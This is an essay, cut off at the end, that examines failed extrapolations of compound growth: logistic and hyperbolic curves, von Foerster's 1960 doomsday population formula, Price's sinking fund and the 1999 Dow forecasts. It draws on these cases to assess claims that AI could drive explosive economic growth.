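# Failed extrapolations of compound growth and what they imply for models of AI-driven explosive growth

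## Compound growth and what AI growth models claim

A quantity grows at a compound rate when each year's increase is a percentage of what has already accumulated, so the increases get larger. Savings accounts, bacterial colonies and national economies all grow this way for a time. A compound-rate extrapolation is a forecast that assumes a past percentage rate, or a past pattern in that rate, will continue. Forecasters have made such extrapolations for world population, stock indices, electricity demand and the speed of computer chips, and many were badly wrong.

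Some economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers argue that machines able to do most human work could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. Sceptics answer that earlier projections of rapid growth failed. The strength of this objection depends on how forecasters built those projections and how economists build the new models. Both start from the arithmetic of compound growth.

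### Three curves

In exponential growth the percentage rate stays fixed. If $y$ is the quantity, $t$ is time and $g$ is the rate, then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = g\,y$$

The doubling time is therefore fixed too. The rule of 70 approximates it by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. A quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 7% doubles in about ten. The rule is less accurate at high rates. For 30% a year it gives 2.3 years, but the exact figure is 2.6.

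In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with the size of the quantity. The simplest case is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a\,y^2$$

where $a$ is a constant and the percentage rate at any moment is $a$ times $y$. Suppose a quantity starts out growing at 2% a year on this pattern. Its first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and the whole endless series of doublings fits into 50 years. At that date the formula gives infinity. No real economy or population can get there, so a hyperbolic formula has to fail at some point before its date, and the practical issue is how long it holds first.

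The logistic curve adds a brake. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write it as

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\left(1-\frac{y}{L}\right)y$$

where $k$ is the early growth rate and $L$ is a ceiling. While $y$ is a small fraction of $L$, the bracket is close to one and the curve is almost exactly exponential. At half the ceiling comes the inflection point, after which each year's increase gets smaller. The table follows three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double about every ten years.

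| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| 60 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 80 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

For twenty years the columns stay within 3% of each other, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves in which growth starts to slow only when the quantity passes half its ceiling. Two such curves with ceilings ten times apart coincide exactly until the one with the lower ceiling reaches half of it, and even perfect data from before that point could not tell them apart.

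A forecaster who assumes no ceiling will eventually overshoot, but one who fits a logistic curve to early data tends to put the ceiling too low and the turning point too soon. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak since then, but production kept rising. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, attributes the bias to the fitting programs, which flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow, especially when the data are noisy. The common remark that every exponential is really an S-curve may well be true, but it doesn't help predict when the curve will bend.

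### The claim beside the record

Few economic series have followed an exponential as closely as output per person in the United States. The economist Charles Jones reports in *The Facts of Economic Growth* that it rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, nearly a 17-fold increase at about 2% a year. Electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that period. Jones remarks, in a passage quoted in the Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that none of them apparently changed the long-run rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he still calls it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though he expects the steps that stay hard to automate to slow the acceleration.

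Explosive growth refers to growth in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The 2% figure instead measures growth in output per person in a country at the technological frontier. World output grows faster, at about 3% a year, because the population is growing and poorer countries are catching up. The world economy doubles in a little over 23 years at 3% growth and would double in under three years at 30%.

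Published forecasts span almost the whole range between these figures. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add perhaps 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years, with the research group Epoch AI, which has suggested growth of more than 20% a year once certain preconditions hold. The AI company Anthropic has published scenarios of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, which the economist Diane Coyle discusses in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, goes further, advising people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, possibly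 because they differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI.

### Levels before rates

Part of the trouble is that growth rates are hard to picture. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, propose asking a different question first: how much richer will people be in 15 years? Only after settling on an answer should the forecaster work out the rate. If output multiplies by $M$ over $n$ years, the annual rate is

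$$g = M^{1/n} - 1$$

An economy needs to grow only 4.7% a year to become twice as rich in 15 years. To become ten times as rich in that time, it needs to grow 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make it a hundred times as rich as it was at the start.

| Growth per year | Doubling time in years | Multiple after 15 years | Multiple after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
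| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 2,600 |

Moll and Imas add that growth would not jump overnight, so output would have to grow even faster in the later years. If it grew at 2% a year for the first five of the 15 years, a tenfold rise would require nearly 25% a year for the remaining ten. Their baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4–5% annual growth, which they consider massive, and they have bet money against much faster growth.

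A multiple of 51 ought to make a forecaster stop and consider what it requires. Somebody has to build an economy 51 times as large, power it and supply it with materials, and somebody has to want its products. A person who has written down only "30%" may not have thought about any of that. But the multiple follows from the rate by arithmetic alone, so it clarifies what the rate implies without adding evidence against it.

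Ordinary growth rates also produce very large increases over time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* repeats an observation by the historian Ian Morris that growth of 3.5% a year, roughly the historical average for the world, would make the economy about 30 times bigger in a century. Morris does not think an economy could get that big by producing more of the same things, so it would have to be a different kind of economy. Similarly, an American in 1870 would have been wrong to dismiss a 17-fold rise in incomes as absurd, because incomes did rise that much. Moll and Imas accept that nothing in standard growth theory confines growth to single digits. They doubt explosive growth because they think the real world will not meet the economic assumptions it requires.

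People who expect explosive growth often also cite the Industrial Revolution. Output per person in the United Kingdom grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02% from 1850 to 1913, some 15 times as fast, and hardly anyone in the 1700s would have believed it. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, thinks this comparison makes explosive growth look more plausible than it should. When industrialisation began, single years with ten times the long-run average growth were fairly common, but such years are much rarer in the modern world economy. Relative to normal year-to-year variation, an acceleration as large as the Industrial Revolution's would take today's frontier economies to about 2.8% a year. This yardstick is debatable, since the noise in early modern output has no obvious bearing on how a new technology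 can change the trend. It does show, however, that the earlier 15-fold rise in growth is a weaker precedent than it sounds.

More recently, countries catching up with richer ones have achieved double-digit growth many times, as the economist Tamay Besiroglu points out in Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*. But those countries could adopt machines and methods that already existed elsewhere, an option that economies at the technological frontier don't have.

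### Extending a rate and modelling its cause

The early part of a growth curve doesn't show where growth will level off, and the level a forecast implies doesn't settle whether the forecast is right, so the argument has to depend on what causes the growth. A forecaster can extend the past rate along a chart, or model what produced that rate and ask whether those causes will persist.

Davidson's report shows that the first method cannot settle this dispute. Frontier output per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and extending that trend gives 2% growth until 2100. But over the past 10,000 years, growth in world output has accelerated. Its annual rate took thousands of years to climb from 0.03% to 0.3%, and only a few hundred to climb from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continues, the rate reaches 30% within decades. Both forecasts extend a real regularity in the data, yet the growth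 rates they predict end up differing by a factor of more than ten.

A causal account can explain both regularities. In Davidson's version, for most of history more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop made growth accelerate. Around 1880 the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as societies grow richer, meant that more output no longer led to more people, and growth settled at a steady rate. The case for explosive growth is that AI could restore this feedback loop. If AI systems can stand in for workers and researchers, more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas and more output. This argument doesn't depend on the old curve continuing, and someone could accept it even if the data for ancient output were worthless.

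Anyone who had simply extended the 2% line would have done well for most of 150 years, so *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about projections of AI companies' revenue, exaggerates in calling extrapolation without a causal explanation "mysticism". Knowing the mechanism does seem to help, though perhaps less than one would hope. Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy early points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling from them, repeating this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when the researchers supplied it. But the estimates scattered slightly more in the second case, and the range of ceilings the researchers allowed in advance was centred on the right answer.

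Causal models also have a weakness, as one side in the Asterisk debate points out. Every model simplifies, and the further an economist takes it from the conditions it was designed to explain, the more likely it is that a previously harmless simplification will make its results wrong. An economy growing at 30% a year is very far from those conditions.

### Five questions for any projection

The same five questions apply to forecasts of population, share prices and AI-driven output, whether the forecaster extrapolated a past growth rate or modelled what causes the growth.

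1. What cause sustained the rate? Behind any percentage lies a process, such as births outnumbering deaths or firms reinvesting their profits. A forecaster who cannot name the process has no way of knowing what would end it.

2. Can something cut that cause? In Davidson's history the cut came from growth itself, because richer parents chose to have fewer children. An AI loop would have its own weak points, wherever output fails to turn into more AI systems or those systems fail to turn into more output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) went through nine counterarguments to a tenfold acceleration, among them regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They judged that none decisively ruled it out, which is a good deal weaker than showing that it will happen.

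3. How far away is a ceiling? The early part of the curve will not tell, so the answer has to come from outside it. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and that gives an epidemiologist a firm upper limit. Nobody has a comparable number for the value of world output, although land and particular natural resources do have limits.

4. Did the thing measured stay the same? A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, and as Jones notes, its owner is not 100 million times more productive. A forecast about chips is therefore not yet a forecast about incomes. Gross domestic product (GDP), the national counterpart of GWP, has problems too. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP figures can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they count enormous capital outlays, and at the same time understate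 its wider effects on productivity. Companies often book the cost of training a model as a current expense when it is closer to an investment.

5. How much rising effort kept the trend going? Over the past 80 years the number of researchers has grown exponentially while frontier output per person has grown at a merely constant rate. Davidson explains this with models in which each further 1% of technological progress takes more research than the last. The steady 2% has needed an ever larger workforce behind it, and as population growth slows, that workforce will probably grow more slowly too. On the same reasoning that leads him to take explosive growth seriously, Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible if nothing replaces the missing researchers.

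## Case record: world population and the 2026 doomsday formula

The best-known hyperbolic forecast concerned world population. In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Mora and Amiot. The paper fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity in late 2026.

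"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" proposed a cause for the acceleration in population growth and derived its curve from that cause, so the case also tests how much a causal explanation makes an extrapolation more reliable.

### The reasoning behind the curve

Let $N$ be the number of people. Each year births add a fraction of $N$ and deaths remove a fraction. The authors call the difference between the two fractions the productivity, $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ stays constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that $\alpha$ falls as $N$ rises, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. That assumption gives the logistic curve, which fits the growth of fruit fly populations in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes.

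Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ from fruit flies because they can communicate. Animals that cannot coordinate have to compete with one another. Those that can will form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition is more versatile, so it copes better with hazards and improves living conditions. On this view $\alpha$ rises with $N$:

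$$\alpha = \alpha_0\,N^{1/k}$$

Here $\alpha_0$ and $k$ are constants that the data must supply. The population then grows according to

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \alpha_0\,N^{1+1/k}$$

Under this equation the quantity $N^{-1/k}$ falls by the same amount every year. A quantity that falls steadily reaches zero on some date $t_0$, and when $N^{-1/k}$ is zero, $N$ is infinite. The solution is

$$N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{k}{t_0 - t}$$

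where $K$ is another constant. The growth rate is therefore $k$ divided by the number of years left. When $k$ is close to one, each doubling uses up about half the remaining time. The authors named $t_0$ "doomsday".

### Fitting two thousand years of estimates

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population from almanacs, encyclopaedias, and League of Nations and UN publications, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. The estimates ran from the time of Christ to the 1950s. A least-squares fit, which minimises the squared gaps between curve and data, gave

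$$t_0 = 2026.87 \pm 5.50, \qquad k = 0.990 \pm 0.009, \qquad K = (1.79 \pm 0.14)\times 10^{11}$$

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The paper initially assumed that productivity depended only weakly on population. With $k$ this close to one, productivity is almost proportional to population, so a population twice as large grows about twice as fast. The argument about coalitions doesn't require such a strong effect, which came entirely from the fit.

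The margin of 5.5 years measures how precisely the data fix the date if population follows this kind of curve, and excludes the chance that the curve is wrong. Even among similar curves, the date was less certain than the margin suggests. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette later fitted curves with singular dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 to data up to 2000. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) reports that all three fit decently, because a small change in the exponent made up for a later date.

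Yakovenko also doubts that one hyperbola describes the whole record, since in his data the hyperbola fits only from about 1700. Before then, population followed a much slower curve that would not have reached infinity until 3130. He attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, the evidence for the 1960 formula came mainly from the two and a half centuries before it was published, rather than from the two millennia in the paper's subtitle.

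As a check, von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But they chose the equation after seeing the whole record, and Charlemagne would have had no reason to pick it. The exercise therefore only resembles a backtest, which tests a forecasting method on past data using only what people knew at the time. They also ran the curve backwards, which put the first human being 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

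### How far the paper was a joke

The fitted value of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but the exact day was chosen for effect. *Science* revisited the paper in October 2026, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The report cites a 1960 *New York Times* account of von Foerster searching the middle of the range for a suitable date and finding a Friday the thirteenth that was also his birthday.

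The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026). Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and in public he never broke character. An early draft of the article had humanity "choke" to death, which the authors changed to "squeezed". When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he mistook it for criticism and wrote a withering reply, which he had to revise hurriedly when he learned the letter was a joke.

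The joke had a serious purpose. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not believe people would breed to infinity and was using the equation to argue for population control. The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population at a chosen level, and mentions heavy taxes on families with more than two children. For this reason, *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) objects to treating the paper as a straightforward failed prediction.

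That defence covers the prediction of an infinite population and its date, but not the forecast for the decades before. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology, having kept pace with population for over 100 generations, would do so for at least three more. They expected population growth to keep accelerating unless people deliberately intervened, and that forecast can fairly be judged against what happened.

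Some people also took the date literally. *‘Doomsday’* (1966), a news item in New Zealand's *The Press*, reports that a scientist named Robert White-Stevens announced "standing room only" on 13 November 2026, with 50 billion people if present trends continued. The world population was then 3.375 billion. Reaching 50 billion in 60 years would have required growth of about 4.6% a year, more than twice the rate at the time.

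### The formula against the count

The table compares the formula with the UN's population estimates. The last two columns give average annual growth over the preceding ten years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
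| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 9.3% | 1.2% |

For more than thirty years the formula underestimated the world's population. For 1975 it gave 3.6 billion, while the actual figure was about 4.1 billion. That year the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target, and found that it was. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article subtitled "Still Ahead of Schedule". Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists both articles. The public health expert Harold Dorn had predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", but he was wrong by decades.

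The actual population dropped below the curve in about 1994. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still finds it above the curve at the halfway point that year, while MacEachern dates the first faltering to around 1993. The two lines were so close at the crossing that small differences in the data are enough to explain the disagreement. After that, the gap widened very quickly.

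The formula's error was visible earlier in growth rates. Its rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the years remaining until doomsday, which gives 2.1% for 1980, when actual growth was about 1.8%. A gap was detectable slightly sooner. Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, remarked that at the then-current rate the world's 4 billion people would become about 15 billion by 2050. That is growth of 1.8% a year, when the formula already required 2.0%.

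When Umpleby reported in 1987 that population was ahead of the formula's schedule, he was right, but for roughly a decade it had been growing more slowly than the formula required. It was still ahead because it had grown faster than the formula in the 1950s and 1960s, building a lead of about 12% that lasted until the mid-1990s.

A hyperbola requires the growth rate to keep rising, but Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that global population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the doomsday paper came out. That was some 25 to 30 years before the population count fell short of the formula's prediction. Nobody could have been certain of the peak in 1970, when a few years of flat growth might have been a pause and several large countries had poor census data. By the late 1980s, doubting it was much harder to justify.

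Critics in the early 1960s focused instead on the fact that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. The formula didn't require such a doubling until 2025, so the objection gave no reason to distrust it for 1980 or 2000. Birth rates set a tighter limit. The highest national rates on record are roughly 50 to 60 births a year per 1,000 people, so even a population in which nobody died could hardly grow by more than 6% a year. The formula passes that rate in about 2010, but actual population growth departed from the formula long before any biological limit mattered.

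### Why the growth rate fell

The cause was the demographic transition. In a poor farming society, birth and death rates are both high, and population grows slowly. Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies then lower the death rate while families stay large, so growth speeds up. Later, growth slows again because couples have fewer children as child survival improves, schooling spreads, and women gain access to contraception and paid work.

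In 1960 much of the world was in the middle of this sequence, with death rates falling fast and birth rates still high. Population growth was accelerating, but only temporarily. In a commentary quoted by Slashdot, the economist Javier Birchenall calls the formula's failure a cautionary tale about extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances".

The mistake is in the derivation, where von Foerster and colleagues combined births and deaths into a single number, $\alpha$, and took it to reflect the standard of living. They assumed that a better life would mean more survivors and hence faster growth. Rising living standards do lower death rates, but they eventually lower birth rates too, and once death rates are low, reducing them further adds little to growth. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer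 children (Gibbs, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026).

There was evidence before 1960 that the pattern might not last. Demographers had already described the shift to lower birth and death rates, and families in Western Europe and North America had been shrinking since the nineteenth century, although the post-war baby boom had interrupted the decline. Von Foerster and his co-authors deliberately used world totals, partly to remove local fluctuations and migration, but this also removed the evidence that the richest countries had already left the pattern.

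Some contemporaries did foresee that social changes could slow population growth. MacEachern found a letter to von Foerster from a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, written in November 1960 after she had read about the paper in *Time*. She was unwillingly pregnant in middle age, and told him that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation "would soon be regulated". Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. In the early 1970s the science writer John Maddox argued in *The Numbers Game* that natural social forces would check the fastest-growing populations within a few decades.

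The 1960 paper states that stopping population growth would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. Its authors thought this would be extraordinarily difficult to arrange. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Some governments, above all China's, used coercion, but most of the fall came from parents' choices. Population is still growing because past growth left the world with many young adults, who are now having children, and because people live longer.

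Part of the coalition argument survives, because only the link from wealth to more people no longer holds. Economists have fitted similar hyperbolas to world output, and Davidson's case for explosive growth relies on AI restoring that link.

### Projections built from births and deaths

The UN's demographers projected births and deaths separately. They divide a population by age and sex and apply a death rate to each group to estimate how many people will survive the next five years. They then apply birth rates to the women of childbearing age to estimate the number of newborns, move everyone up one age group, and repeat. A forecaster using this method in 1960 had to write down a birth rate for each period until 2000, so anyone could see and question an assumption that couples would keep having as many children as before.

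The world population in 2000 was close to 6.2 billion. The UN's main projection for that year was about 6.3 billion when made in 1957 and about 6.1 billion when made in 1963. The doomsday formula gave 6.9 billion, which was about 12% too high. Some of the UN's accuracy was luck, since errors for different regions partly cancelled out.

The UN's forecasts had not always been so accurate. In 1951 it projected a 1980 population of 3.0 to 3.6 billion, which was too low mainly because it expected death rates to fall much more slowly than they did. The actual population was 4.4 billion. The doomsday formula gave 4.0 billion, closer than the top of the UN's range. Forecasting births and deaths separately does not guarantee that either forecast will be right. It is more useful than the formula when the trend changes, because a forecaster who sees birth rates falling can put the new rates into the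 calculation, while the formula has no input for birth rates.

By the 1990s demographers were discussing an end to population growth. Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) reports a study suggesting that the population, then 5.8 billion, might reach 10.6 billion within 80 years but would probably never double again.

### A refit, and the world in November 2026

Hyperbolas still attract physicists. Yakovenko refitted the curve to population data up to 2023 and found that the years from 1700 to 2000 point to a singularity in 2030, close to the original date. After 2000 the data depart from the curve. He therefore replaced the formula with one that bends before reaching infinity:

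$$N = \frac{C}{\sqrt{(t_s - t)^2 + \tau^2}}$$

Here $t_s$ is 2030, $C$ is a constant and $\tau$, the cutoff, is 32 years. Far from 2030, the expression approximates the old hyperbola. In 2030 it reaches a maximum of $C/\tau$, or 8.23 billion people, and then it declines as a mirror image of the rise. Yakovenko justifies the cutoff by arguing that population growth cannot have a timescale much shorter than a human life.

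His curve follows the past three centuries closely, but like the original, the forecast doesn't account for births or deaths by age. It has population falling to 5.8 billion by 2062, an average loss of about 75 million people a year. In the early 2020s, births exceeded deaths by roughly 70 million a year. Yakovenko's data put world population at 8.062 billion in 2023, and at that pace of growth it would have passed the forecast peak of 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. He allows that the decline might come a decade or two late, which he considers minor on the scale of human history, but that is a large margin for a peak forecast only five years ahead.

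The UN's 2024 projections put the peak in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion. That date depends heavily on future birth rates, and Yakovenko notes that recent revisions have moved it earlier. The UN's peak is still more than fifty years later than his and more than two billion people higher.

According to UN projections, the world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026 and was growing at a little over 0.8% a year. Gibbs reported that day that many countries were worried about low birth rates, ageing populations and shrinking workforces.

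## Case record: stock indices and compound returns

On paper, interest can compound indefinitely. In 1772 Richard Price, a Welsh clergyman who wrote on insurance and public finance, calculated what a penny lent at the birth of Christ would have become. At 5% compound interest, he claimed in *An Appeal to the Public, on the Subject of the National Debt*, it would have grown to more than the value of 150 million earths of solid gold. At simple interest, which is paid only on the original penny, it would have come to about seven shillings and fourpence.

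At 5%, money doubles about every 14 years, so the penny would have doubled about 125 times. The example became a textbook exercise, and Brief (1979) discusses the version that Francis Baily set in 1808. The calculation leaves out the borrower, who has to pay the interest out of income every year. Nobody's income has grown at 5% a year for eighteen centuries.

### Price's fund and Hamilton's objection

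Price wanted to revive Britain's sinking fund, a stream of tax revenue reserved for repaying the national debt. Parliament had set it up in 1716, but ministers had been diverting its money to other uses since 1733. In one of Price's examples, the state puts aside £200,000 a year to repay debt that carries 5% interest. The first repayment saves £10,000 a year in interest. The state keeps collecting the taxes that covered this interest and adds them to the fund, which repays £210,000 in the second year and £220,500 in the third. Over 86 years, the fund repays £262 million. The original £200,000 a year accounts for only £17.2 million of that total. Taxpayers supply the other £245 million by continuing to pay interest on debt that the fund has already repaid.

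That plan does reduce debt if the money comes from a budget surplus. But Price also argued that a state could borrow to feed the fund, because it would pay simple interest on its loans while the fund earned compound interest. He admitted that in private life this "would be justly deemed absurd". By his figures, a government that had borrowed half a million pounds a year since 1716 would have repaid £100 million of old debt by 1772 and taken on £28 million in new loans, a gain of £72 million. It would also have needed extra taxes, rising by £20,000 every year, to pay the interest on those loans. Those taxes, invested at the same 4%, would have grown to £72 million without any borrowing.

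Edward Ross's *Sinking Funds* (1892) describes what happened when the prime minister, William Pitt, adopted Price's theories in 1786. Commissioners received £1 million a year to buy government debt, and the Treasury kept paying them interest on the debt they bought. At first the money came from a real surplus. War with France ended the surplus in 1793, but Parliament kept enlarging the fund while borrowing. By 1803 the fund's annual income had reached £6.3 million, while the debt had doubled from £238 million to £481 million, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Funding System* (1823).

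In 1813 Robert Hamilton, a professor at Aberdeen, examined Price's arguments and concluded that only an excess of revenue over expenditure can pay off a debt, since a fund that holds the government's own debt earns only what taxpayers put in. According to Hansard, a speaker in the Commons on 25 July 1822 made the point with the example of a man who owes £1,000 at 5% and saves £10 a year at the same rate. He ends up no better off than if he had paid £10 a year off the loan. After ten years he would have about £126 in savings. If he had instead paid down the loan, and put the interest this saved him towards it as well, he would owe about £126 less.

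A parliamentary committee estimated in 1828 that Britain had borrowed £330 million at about 5% to repay the same amount of debt carrying about 4.5%. The difference cost £1.6 million a year for 43 years. Ross traces the mistake to treating government debt as productive property. Shares are better suited to compounding, because a company's profits come from its customers rather than its shareholders.

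### The forecasts of 1999

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, rose from 875 at the end of 1981 to 9,181 at the end of 1998, or nearly 15% a year. *Warren Buffett turns out to be more prescient about stocks than politics* (Loomis, 2016) cites a survey that the broker PaineWebber and the pollster Gallup released in July 1999. Investors with less than five years' experience expected to earn 22.6% a year for the next ten years, which would have multiplied their money almost eightfold. Those with more than 20 years' experience expected 12.9%. Ten years after the survey's release, the Dow was about 14% lower.

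Several books used a forecast for the Dow as their title. David Elias's *Dow 40,000* assumed 9% annual growth, and Charles Kadlec's *Dow 100,000* assumed about 11%. Both rates were well below that of the preceding boom, so neither book simply extrapolated from the boom. James Glassman and Kevin Hassett's *Dow 36,000* rested on a different argument.

| Forecast | Basis | Due | Dow when due | First close above the level |
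|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias: 40,000 | 9% a year | 2016 | 19,763 (end of year) | May 2024 |
| Kadlec: 100,000 | About 11% a year | 2020 | 30,606 (end of year) | Not by early December 2026 |
| Glassman and Hassett: 36,000 | Higher valuation | 2002–2004 | About 10,100 (September 2004) | November 2021 |

The Dow is still far below Kadlec's level. Its highest close up to mid-November 2026 was 54,349, on 5 August, according to Morningstar's *DJIA Falls 0.36% to 52297.09* (2026). Similar forecasts continued after the crash began in 2000. Robert Zuccaro published *Dow 30,000 by 2008* in December 2001, and the index finished 2008 at 8,776.

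Glassman and Hassett started from the standard formula for the value of a share whose dividends grow at a constant rate:

$$P = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

Here $P$ is the price, $D$ is next year's dividend, $r$ is the annual return investors demand and $g$ is the growth rate of dividends. Investors had always demanded a higher return from shares than from bonds to compensate for the extra risk. Glassman and Hassett thought shares were no riskier than bonds for people who held them for a long time, and expected the extra return to disappear as investors realised this.

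A small change in $r$ has a large effect on the share price. If the dividend is $2, investors demand 7% and dividends grow at 5%, the share is worth $100. If investors accept 5.5%, it is worth $400, even though the company's prospects are the same. After that jump, the price grows only as fast as dividends do. The forecast was therefore for a single rise to a new level, and it didn't depend on any past growth rate continuing.

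The forecast failed because investors went on demanding the extra return. Glassman told Regan (2021, *Remember 'Dow 36,000'?*) that he and Hassett had wrongly equated risk with the volatility of share prices, and that he regretted suggesting the rise would come soon. The two had bet a critic that the Dow would be at least 23,000 after ten years. They lost, and each gave $1,000 to the Salvation Army, according to Lair's *The Ghost of Dow 36,000*. Their error is a different kind of warning from Elias's or Kadlec's, because they named a cause and had a respectable formula for its effect. The formula turned a modest mistake about investors' attitudes into a price several times too high.

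### Testing Buffett's arithmetic

In his letter to Berkshire Hathaway shareholders for 2007, Warren Buffett attacked high expectations for stock returns by working out the index levels they implied. He noted that the Dow rose from 66 to 11,497 over the twentieth century, which is only 5.3% a year. At the same rate, it would reach about 2,000,000 by the end of 2099. "Does anyone really believe this is the most likely outcome?" he asked. People who expected shares to return 10% a year, with 2% from dividends and 8% from rising prices, were implicitly forecasting a Dow of about 24,000,000.

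More than a quarter of the century has passed. The table starts from 11,497 at the end of 1999, and its latest close comes from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

| Path | Dow on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5.3% a year | 46,200 |
| Actual, 5.7% a year | 50,761 |
| 8% a year | 91,300 |

The Dow is ahead of the 5.3%-a-year path that leads to 2,000,000. On that path, it would have reached about 35,500 on 2 November 2021, the day it first closed above 36,000. The index eventually reached the target in *Dow 36,000* by growing at roughly its old average rate, without the revaluation that Glassman and Hassett had predicted.

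The 8% path looks as fanciful by this test as Buffett thought, but the test starts near the top of a boom. The Dow rose about 7.3% a year from the end of 2007, two months before he signed the letter. At 8% a year from that date, it would have reached about 56,900, only 12% above the actual close. Neither period shows where the index will be in 2099, but the record so far gives no reason to dismiss 2,000,000 just because it sounds ridiculous. Buffett's calculation has the same limits as Moll and Imas's exercise, in which they choose a level before a rate.

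Much of the apparent absurdity of a Dow at 2,000,000 in 2099 comes from inflation. US consumer prices rose about twentyfold in the twentieth century. If they do so again, that level will be worth 100,000 in 1999 prices, less than nine times the Dow's level in 1999. Inflation doesn't exaggerate forecasts of explosive growth in this way, because they refer to inflation-adjusted output.

### Where returns come from

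Buffett had a better argument than the size of the number. A share's price is the company's earnings per share multiplied by its valuation, the amount investors will pay for each dollar of earnings. An investor's annual return is therefore roughly

$$\text{return} \approx \text{dividend yield} + \text{earnings growth} + \text{change in valuation}$$

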